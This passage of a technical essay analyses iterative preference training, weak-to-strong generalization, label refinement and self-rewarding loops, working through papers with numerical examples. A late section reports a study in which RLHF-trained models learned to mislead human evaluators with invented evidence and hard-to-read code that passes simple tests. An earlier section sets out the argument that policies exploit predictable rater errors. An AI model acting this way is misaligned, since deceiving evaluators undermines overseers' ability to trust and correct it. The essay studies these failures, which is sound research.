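Retraining on the policy's own outputs can correct a ranking in this setting. Suppose response A beats both B and C 55% of the time, while B beats C 95% of the time. A majority prefers A to either alternative, but against an equal mix of all three, B wins 63% of the time and A 53%. With β = 0.1 and a fixed uniform reference, one round of training from a uniform policy therefore gives B a probability of 71% and A 26%. The new policy rarely produces C, so B benefits less from beating it. A becomes the most likely response in the second round, and the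 probabilities converge to about 54% for A, 41% for B and 5% for C.

Chen and colleagues prove that no fixed sampling distribution puts the majority's favorite first for every set of preferences. But for any particular set with such a favorite, some distribution does, such as one that samples the favorite most of the time.

### When the policy keeps circling

Cyclic preferences can prevent the loop from settling. Take three responses, each of which beats the next with probability 1/2 + a, and let π0 and μ0 be uniform. An equal mix of the three is then a fixed point of the update. Close to it, each round rotates the policy's deviation from the equal mix and multiplies its size by

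√(α² + a²λ²/(3β²)).

If the expression under the root is greater than 1, small deviations grow and the policy keeps oscillating. The table gives the KL weight needed to avoid this when each response beats the next 80% of the time (a = 0.3).

| How far the reference follows the policy (α) | KL weight needed if all responses come from the current policy | KL weight needed if half do |
|---|---|---|
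| 0 (fixed) | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 1 (latest policy) | none is enough | none is enough |

With β = 0.1 and a fixed reference, the policy therefore oscillates if it supplies all the responses, but settles if half come from the fixed distribution. The last row is consistent with Liu and colleagues' test, in which iterative IPO spiraled.

Chen and colleagues recommend a smaller α for stability. That is good advice if β stays the same, but changing α also changes where the loop settles. Setting π_{t+1} = π_t = π in the update gives

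π(y) ∝ π0(y) exp(P(y ≻ μ)/(β(1 − α))),

so the effective KL weight is β(1 − α). A fixed reference with β = 0.1 has the same fixed points as α = 0.8 with β = 0.5, because both have an effective weight of 0.1. With fully on-policy sampling, the first oscillates in the 80% cycle, whereas the second shrinks small deviations by about 13% per round. A reference that partly follows the policy can therefore help, provided that each round takes a smaller step.

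A second theorem guarantees convergence from any starting policy and for any preferences if

α + λ‖A‖/(2β) < 1.

Here A is the matrix of win probabilities with 1/2 subtracted from each entry, and ‖A‖ is its largest singular value. The condition holds exactly when the effective KL weight is above λ‖A‖/2. In the 80% cycle, ‖A‖ is 0.52, so fully on-policy training needs an effective weight above 0.26. At an effective weight of 0.1, the guarantee holds only if less than about 38% of the responses come from the current policy.

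This condition is sufficient but not necessary. For λ = 1, the update is a mirror descent step with learning rate 1/β in the regularized game, and Liu and colleagues proved that mirror descent converges if the steps are small enough. If the preferences are unknown, the condition is too strict to be useful for large sets of responses. With a thousand responses, Chen and colleagues' general bound on ‖A‖ leads to a required effective weight of about 250, and training can then change the odds between two responses by at most 0.4%.

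### From a narrow majority to near certainty

Preferences without cycles can lead to the opposite problem, a policy that almost always gives the same response. Chen and colleagues study preferences in which a higher-ranked response does at least as well as a lower-ranked one against every opponent. The Bradley-Terry model has this property.

Suppose there are only two responses, and one beats the other 60% of the time. The better response's win rate against any mixture of the two is 10 percentage points higher than the other's, so it doesn't matter how the developer samples them. Its log-odds converge to their value under the reference plus 0.1/(β(1 − α)). With a uniform reference and β = 0.1, the better response ends up with a probability of 73% if α = 0, 88% if α = 0.5 and 99.995% if α = 0.9. If α = 1, its odds grow by a factor of e every round without limit.

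With more than two responses, on-policy sampling can strengthen the effect. Consider three responses with Bradley-Terry rewards of 2, 1 and 0. Against an equal mix of all three, the best response's win rate is 20 points higher than the second's. Against an equal mix of only the top two, the difference is 23 points, because both usually beat the weakest response, so comparisons with it do less to distinguish them. As the policy drops the weakest response, it therefore separates the top two more strongly.

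For α below 1, Chen and colleagues' theorem states that the best response's probability eventually exceeds

1 − 1/(exp(λδ/(2β(1 − α))) − 1).

Here δ is 1 − λ times the smallest gap in win rate against μ0 between any response and the next-ranked one. In the two-response case with α = 0.9 and λ = 0.5, the guarantee is about 60%, far below the actual 99.995%.

However, the bound leaves out the reference policy and can fail if the reference favors the worse response. If π0 gives the better response once in about 22,000 samples, the same loop settles at 50%, below the supposed minimum of 60%. Chen and colleagues also argue that a more diverse reference can't prevent concentration, because repeated rounds dilute its influence. But for α below 1, π0 appears at full strength in the formula for the fixed point, so repeated rounds don't dilute it, although a low effective KL weight can outweigh it.

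To test their theory, Chen and colleagues built preference tables for sets of four responses from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses on several qualities. For each pair of responses, they picked one quality at random and converted the difference in ratings into a win probability. This produced 118 cyclic tables and 4,924 with the strong ranking described above. As α or λ/β increased, simulated IPO oscillated more on the cyclic tables and concentrated more on the others. They report similar behavior for DPO. The simulations did not involve training language models. The random choice of qualities could also itself create cycles, so the count of 118 is weak evidence of how often people's overall preferences are cyclic.

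Whether concentration is a fault depends on the source of the 60% majority. If it comes from noisy judgments about a response that is better, a developer who wants the highest reward should welcome a policy that chooses that response almost every time. If it reflects a difference in taste, 40% of users will almost never get the answer they prefer. The majority may also come from a labeler's bias, as in the earlier example with persuasive answers.

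## When the labeler is weaker than the policy

When the labeler is less capable than the policy, its error rate depends on what the policy produces, whereas a fixed bias gives a response the same wrong score no matter how good the policy is. A first-year student, for example, can spot the mistakes in a classmate's proof but may miss those in a professor's. A policy can still outperform its labeler if the labeler's mistakes are hard to learn, but it picks up mistakes that follow a pattern, and training can make these harder for the labeler to notice.

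### An error rate that depends on the policy

Let e(π) be the probability that the labeler picks the wrong answer when comparing a right and a wrong answer from policy π. Suppose the reference follows the policy, and each round rewards a response with its win rate against the current policy. One exact round then multiplies the odds of a right answer by

exp((1/2 − e(π))/β).

If the labeler's error rate e stays at 30%, the share of right answers, a, grows every round and approaches 100%. But suppose the remaining mistakes become harder to spot as the policy improves, so that e = 0.2 + 0.4a. For a policy that starts with 25% right answers, the error rate is still 30% in the first round, and a developer who measured it only then would predict accuracy approaching 100%. In fact, the error rate reaches 50% at a = 0.75, and progress stops there. A policy that started at 90% would get worse until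 it fell to 75%, provided the steps are small enough not to overshoot.

The guarantee for equilibrium policies breaks down at the step that exchanges the labeler's preferences for the ideal ones. That step costs at most ε, the labeler's largest error on any pair. Only pairs with one response from the trained policy π̃ and one from a rival π' matter, so we can replace ε with the average error on those pairs:

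P⋆(π̃ ≻ π') ≥ 1/2 − ε(π̃, π').

This is still correct, but nobody can measure ε(π̃, π') before π̃ exists. A developer can measure the average error on pairs from the starting model. If π̃ gives each response at most R times as often as the starting model does, and the rival π' at most R' times as often, then ε(π̃, π') is at most RR' times that average. In the example with 1% persuasive flawed answers, the average error was 0.7 percentage points. A policy that gives only flawed answers has R = 100, which raises the limit to 70 points, while the actual error is 35 points. With a limit of 70 points, the guaranteed win rate is below zero and therefore useless. Probability ratios after RLHF can exceed 70 billion, and with R that large, the starting error would have to be below one in a trillion to keep the limit small.

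Bounds that count wrong labels fail in a similar way. Suppose one label in 1,000 is wrong in the first rounds, so a developer plans for C = 1,000 wrong labels in a million comparisons. If the rate climbs steadily to 1% by the end, the total is about 5,500, and the guarantee no longer holds. For hidden rewards, the loss is at most the range of the bias over all responses the policy might give, but a more capable policy can give responses that nobody considered when estimating that range.

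The labeler may also judge the same pair differently from one round to the next. Dandekar and colleagues suggest that labelers may base their beliefs about a system's abilities partly on how it currently behaves. A labeler who has just watched a policy improve might then accept a risky answer they would have rejected earlier. In that case no fixed set of preferences generates the labels, so the convergence theorems don't apply.

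### How a student can outperform its teacher

The hopeful view is that a capable model already knows much of what the labeler is trying to teach, so that even poor labels can be enough to bring it out. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI with models in place of people. They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels. The measure of success was the share of the performance gap recovered,

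(student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy),

where the ceiling is the accuracy of the large model when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60% and the ceiling is 90%, a student that scores 75% has recovered half of the gap.

Students trained on a weaker teacher's labels beat the teacher in nearly every setting. On 22 language classification tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half of the gap between the teacher's performance and its own when trained on correct labels. Adding a loss term that reinforced the student's own confident predictions raised the median recovery from about 25% to nearly 80% where teacher and student were furthest apart in capability. On chess puzzles, students of the weakest teachers recovered almost none of the gap.

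The third setting, reward modeling on ChatGPT's preference data, is the closest of the three to the loops in the convergence theorems. In this setting, students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. Burns and colleagues also tried using a series of intermediate-sized models, each labeling data for the next larger one. This helped with chess but not with reward modeling.

Why should a student ever beat the labels it trains on? Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give one answer. Suppose the teacher mislabels a share α of the examples in a class, with α below one half. Call two examples neighbors if they are similar, for instance if one paraphrases the other. If mislabeled examples have many correctly labeled neighbors, a student that treats neighbors alike cannot copy the teacher's mistakes without also getting many correct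 labels wrong. For a student that is consistent across all neighbors, the theorem states that

student's error ≤ disagreement with the teacher + α(1 − 3c/2),

where c measures how well the correctly labeled examples connect to the mislabeled ones. With c = 0, this is the trivial bound, which simply adds the two error rates. A student that makes no mistakes disagrees with the teacher on exactly the share α, so its bound is α(2 − 3c/2). The theorem can therefore certify that such a student beats its teacher only if c is above 2/3.

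Lang and colleagues tested the theory on movie reviews. The teacher was a crude rule that counted the words "incredible" and "horrible", and the student was a simple classifier that used a pretrained model's representation of the text.

| Reviews | Connection c | Teacher's error | Student's error | Bound (tighter version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.85 | 11% | 4% | 5% |
| Positive | 0.50 | 33% | 35% | 37% |

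The student corrected the teacher's errors on negative reviews but did slightly worse than it on positive ones, in line with the theory. The error figures are the worst of five runs. A student that only counted words could have copied the teacher's rule exactly and learned nothing more.

A labeler who falls for persuasive answers violates these conditions. They mislabel most comparisons between a persuasive flawed answer and a sound one. Rewording a persuasive answer usually leaves it persuasive, so the neighbors of a mislabeled pair tend to be mislabeled too. The connection c is then close to zero, and the theorem does not guarantee any correction.

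A second explanation comes from geometry. Suppose the student can represent the truth and picks, from a convex set of functions, the one closest to the teacher in mean squared error. Then

student's error ≤ teacher's error − (distance between student and teacher),

with all three terms measured as mean squares. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves a version of this for differences between output distributions. The student gains only from what it fails to copy. For example, a teacher might have a mean squared error of 0.10, of which 0.08 looks like noise to a linear student and 0.02 is a preference for length that the student can express. After unlimited training the student's error is 0.02, all of it due to length.

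The convergence theorems for hidden rewards need almost the opposite, a learner that can express the bias as well as the true reward. A more flexible model therefore suits those theorems better but is less likely to correct the labeler's errors.

More labels can do harm for the same reason. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study linear regression in which teacher and student have the same capacity and both train to convergence. The student beats the teacher exactly when the number of teacher-labeled examples lies in an intermediate range. With too few labels, the student learns too little about the task, and with too many it reproduces the teacher's noise. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) likewise finds that training the student for fewer steps can filter out part of the teacher's noise.

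The student's gain over the teacher can be large. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, analyze two-layer networks with random features and find cases in which the student's error scales with the square of the teacher's, so cutting the teacher's error tenfold cuts the student's a hundredfold. With other learning targets or stopping times, the gain is smaller or disappears. These are stylized models with single-example labels, and none covers a policy that then optimizes against what it has learned.

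### When the errors are easy to learn

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI is likely to be catastrophic, argued in 2022 that human raters make regular, predictable errors that can be described briefly, so the best explanation of their ratings includes those errors. A learner that models the ratings faithfully will therefore misrepresent what people want, and a policy that maximizes the predicted ratings will look for cases that raters score too highly. He thinks a better optimizer can't fix this, because the problem comes from the raters.

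The simpler such an explanation is, the faster a learner adopts it. Suppose a learner initially considers the correct account of quality 1,000 times as likely as one that adds a weakness for persuasive answers. The first account predicts that flawed answers win 27% of comparisons with sound ones, and the second predicts 62%. If the labels follow the second, each such comparison shifts the log-odds toward it by 0.27 on average, so about 26 comparisons make the two accounts equally likely. A batch of 1,300 random pairs from the starting model contains that many. Random errors have no such simple explanation, so the learner would have to store each one as a separate exception, which would add at least as much complexity as it gained in fit.

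In Burns and colleagues' experiments, larger students agreed less with their teachers' mistakes than smaller ones did, even though they had more capacity to copy them. This seems at first to contradict Yudkowsky, but the teachers were small language models, whose mistakes a large model may not have learned to represent. Burns and colleagues point out that future models will probably represent human behavior well because they learn from so much human text, which may make human mistakes easier to imitate. The students had also been trained on human-level answers to similar tasks before the experiment, which may have made good performance unusually easy to elicit.

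Burns and colleagues' students also overfitted to their teachers' errors. In reward modeling with a large gap between teacher and student, accuracy often rose at first, then fell before the student had seen all the data once. Stopping at peak accuracy would have recovered about five percentage points more of the gap, but finding the peak requires correct labels. With unlimited data, Burns and colleagues expect a student to imitate its teacher perfectly and recover none of the gap.

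The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how completely the learner fits the raters. Yudkowsky's argument is about a learner that fits them completely, while the hopeful results are about learners that stop earlier or can't fit them completely. An iterative loop is a poor way to stop early because it keeps adding labels, and it collects them on the policy's latest responses, where a weak labeler is most likely to be wrong.

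### Improving the data instead of the policy

*Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) compares two uses of the same weak feedback. In its main setting, Gemma 2B supervised the larger Mistral 7B on GSM8K, a set of math word problems. Gemma wrote solutions for Mistral to imitate, and a second copy of Gemma judged which of two solutions was better. After imitation training, Mistral's solutions were correct more often than the ones it had imitated, which is again weak-to-strong generalization. Mistral was then trained with several rounds of DPO, each with new comparisons.

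The alternative, iterative label refinement (ILR), uses the comparisons to correct the solutions, not to train the model directly. Each round has four steps.

1. Split the stored solutions into two halves, and train a separate model to imitate each half.
2. Have each model write new solutions to the problems in the half that it has not seen.
3. Ask the labeler to compare each new solution with the stored one. Replace up to 15% of the stored solutions, starting with those where the labeler is most confident.
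4. Train a fresh model from the base model on the revised set.

The table shows accuracy on test problems. Robust DPO corrects for a known rate of random label flips, and conservative DPO, a related method, trains towards less certain labels.

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 35.9% | 35.2% | 34.6% | 34.1% |
| Robust DPO | 35.7% | 34.9% | 33.9% | 33.9% |
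| Conservative DPO | 35.9% | 35.4% | 35.6% | 35.3% |
| IPO | 36.0% | 35.7% | 35.0% | 34.6% |
| ILR | 36.5% | 37.4% | 38.5% | 37.9% |

More rounds of DPO made the model worse, and correcting for random label flips didn't help, as one would expect if the small model's errors depend on content. DPO improved the same starting model when a perfect judge supplied the comparisons, so the weak comparisons caused the decline. ILR also did better than DPO with Llama 3 70B on math and database queries, and with Mistral 7B on following instructions safely.

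Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt trace DPO's failure to the KL weight, β. Smaller values of β gave better results with a perfect judge, but with the weak judge a small β led to over-optimization, and only a large one brought any improvement. A large β also prevents the big changes needed to undo errors the model learned by imitation. ILR avoids this problem by restarting from the base model each round, which lets the model change a great deal without accumulating the effects of earlier optimization. Wolf and colleagues also got their most reliable results by restarting the policy from the base model.

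A version of DPO that used fresh comparisons with the stored solutions still fell to 34.8% by the fourth round, so these comparisons do not explain the difference.

According to Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, ILR improves the data as long as the labeler picks the better solution more than half the time, but this is only enough if the new solutions are at least as accurate as the stored ones. Suppose 50% of the stored solutions and 40% of the new ones are right, independently of each other. A new solution could then correct a stored one on 20% of problems but replace a right solution with a wrong one on 30%. The labeler would have to be right more than 60% of the time for the data to improve on average. The requirement gets stricter as the stored solutions improve, unless the new ones keep pace. In the experiments, replacing stored solutions without any comparisons made the models worse, so ILR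 still depends on a sufficiently accurate labeler.

A test with crowdworkers gave similar results. They had one to two minutes to write each of 1,000 answers and up to a minute for each comparison. After two rounds, ILR had improved Llama 3 70B more than DPO had. The workers seem to have compared answers fairly well despite the time limit, since the results resembled those with bad demonstrations and a reliable judge, so the test is better evidence about correcting bad demonstrations than about weak comparisons. The workers also accepted fewer of the model's answers in the second round, perhaps because those answers had become harder to judge or were no longer clearly better than what the workers had written.

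### Human evaluators before and after training

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured something close to e(π) using human evaluators. In one task, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model picked one of two answers to a question about a long story and argued for it. In the other, a coding model of similar size wrote programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer and could consult the story. They had ten minutes to judge a program and could run it on their own tests. They did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

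| Task and training reward | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model trained on general chat preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing the two easiest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models barely became more accurate, but people approved their outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often. The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase there can't come from a change in which problems the model failed. The wrong outputs themselves had become more convincing. Arguments for wrong answers became more consistent and cited invented evidence that evaluators found more plausible. Wrong programs became harder to read and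 passed the simple tests that people tend to write. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for being correct in a control experiment, accuracy rose and people's acceptance of wrong outputs increased much less.

Wen and colleagues present this as a result of ordinary RLHF, but *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) describes serious problems in the code. In the question task, training cut the stories from an average of about 5,000 tokens to a few hundred. For some 86% to 88% of questions, the remaining text was not enough to determine the answer. The reward models were given none of the story, so they could not judge whether an answer was correct, and the policy could not learn to answer correctly. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original setup, the policy ended up choosing the same option, A or B, about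 98% of the time.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training for the general reward model, with the full story and a newer Llama model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original run it had stayed at about 50%. They then kept their other changes but again cut the stories short for the policy and withheld them from the reward model. The policy learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. They reran only this setting and did not repeat the study with people. The programming task had a milder form of the same problem, with about a third of the prompts cut off.

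Wen and colleagues have replied that they limited the judge's information deliberately, because people short of time can't check everything either. Their paper doesn't mention this, though, and the question-answering results are poor evidence about standard RLHF. They are better evidence about an extreme case of a weak labeler. A judge who has not read the story can reward only how convincing an argument sounds, and training against such a judge raised the error rate of people who could read it. In the repaired setup, the policy could earn reward more easily by being right than by sounding right. How strongly training pushes a policy to mislead therefore depends on how much of the truth the labeler can see.

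Neither this experiment nor the one on label refinement establishes how fast e(π) rises in current systems, because both used models from 2023 and 2024 that are much weaker than those of late 2026. Wen and colleagues also measured their evaluators only before and after a single training run, and never fed the evaluators' judgments back into another round.

### A policy that labels itself

A policy that labels its own responses is an extreme case, because the labeler's errors are then the policy's own. In self-rewarding training, the model judges its answers, trains on those judgments, and uses the updated model as the next judge. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, prove what they describe as the first rigorous guarantees for this loop. As a stand-in for the model's judgment, they use the log-probability of a response,

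r_t(y) = log π_t(y).

Each round samples n pairs from the current policy, scores them this way, and fits the next policy with a squared-error version of DPO. (Fu and colleagues write their objective with the inverse of the KL weight, but their loss and their theorem treat β as it is used here.) With the current policy as reference, one exact round gives

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) exp(log π_t(y)/β) = π_t(y)^(1 + 1/β).

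The update raises every probability to a power greater than one and renormalizes, which makes likely answers more likely without using any outside information. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer 40% of the time, the right one 35% of the time, and a third answer the remaining 25%. At β = 1, the wrong answer's share rises to 46%, 58%, 73%, 89% and 99% over five rounds, and the right answer's share ends at about 1%.

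#### The one-step lower bound

With finitely many samples, the difficulty is finding the most likely answer at all. Fu and colleagues measure it by

κ_0 = E[1/π_0(y*)],

where y* is the starting model's most likely answer to a prompt, and the average is over prompts. In the example, κ_0 is 2.5. For long answers it can be enormous. If no word in a 100-word answer has a probability above 90%, the whole answer has a probability of at most 0.003%, and κ_0 is at least 37,000.

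One round fails on a prompt if the new policy gives its own most likely answer a probability of at most 1/2. Fu and colleagues prove that in the hardest cases, every algorithm that uses n samples fails on a share of prompts of at least order

√(κ_0 log|Π|/n),

up to logarithmic factors, where |Π| is the number of candidate policies. When κ_0 is about as large as n, a single round can't be reliable.

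A low top probability matters because models usually write one word at a time, and choosing the likeliest word at each step can miss the likeliest answer. Suppose the first word is "yes" with probability 60%, followed by one of two equally likely endings, or "no" with probability 40%, followed by a single ending. Choosing "yes" leads to an answer with a probability of 30%, while the "no" answer has 40%. If the top answer has more than half of the probability, this method always finds it.

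#### What more rounds add

For T rounds, Fu and colleagues bound the share of prompts on which the final policy gives its most likely answer a probability of at most 1 − δ. Up to logarithmic factors, the bound is

(1/(γδ√n)) · [1/√c + √κ_0/(1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2)].

Here c is the lowest probability that any policy in the run gives its most likely answer on any prompt, and γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the best and second-best answers. The theorem also assumes that the class of candidate policies contains the optimum and that β is at most of order 1/√n. The term with κ_0 shrinks exponentially as T grows, and Fu and colleagues conclude that repeated rounds overcome a poor starting model.

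That conclusion is too strong, because the starting model also enters through c. The definition of c includes round zero, so 1/π_0(y*) is at most 1/c on every prompt, and therefore κ_0 ≤ 1/c. The second term in the brackets is never larger than the first, even after one round, so further rounds can at most halve the bound. If the starting model is very unsure on even one prompt, the bound stays large however many rounds are run. For example, with c = 0.01, κ_0 = 50 and n = 10,000, the bracketed expression is about 17.1 after one round, 12.1 after two and 10.6 after three, and it never falls below 10.

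#### What would make the answer right?

The theorem measures success by the probability the final policy assigns to its most likely answer, so a model that always gives the same wrong answer gets a perfect score. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the early rounds do not aim at an external preference, but they describe the process as a safeguard against a flawed model amplifying its biases. The example with the 40% wrong answer shows that the exact update does amplify them.

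In terms of e(π), this labeler is never wrong where the right answer is more probable than the wrong one, and always wrong where it is less probable. Self-training therefore helps if the model's most likely answer is right more often than a random sample from it. Suppose that on 70% of prompts the model gives the right answer 60% of the time, and on the rest it gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 50%. Its accuracy is 51% before training and approaches 70% afterwards. If only 40% of prompts are of the first kind, accuracy starts at 42% and falls to 40%. In both cases, the model almost stops giving right answers on prompts where they were not already the most likely, which could make them hard for a better labeler to recover later.

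A model that is usually right can still have a wrong answer as its most probable response. Suppose it gives the right answer 60% of the time, in six equally likely phrasings, and a wrong answer 15% of the time, always in the same words. Each right phrasing has a probability of only 10%, so the wrong answer is the most probable response, and self-training converges to it. Adding up the probabilities of responses that mean the same thing would avoid this, but someone or something has to decide which responses are equivalent. Log-probability also tends to favor short answers. Ten words with a probability of 70% each have a higher joint probability than a hundred words with 95% each.

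A model may do better if it checks its answers instead of scoring them by how likely it was to write them, since checking an answer can be easier than finding one. The theorem doesn't cover that case. For the log-probability reward, a developer can test the condition before any self-training by comparing the accuracy of the model's most likely answers with the accuracy of its random samples on prompts with known answers.
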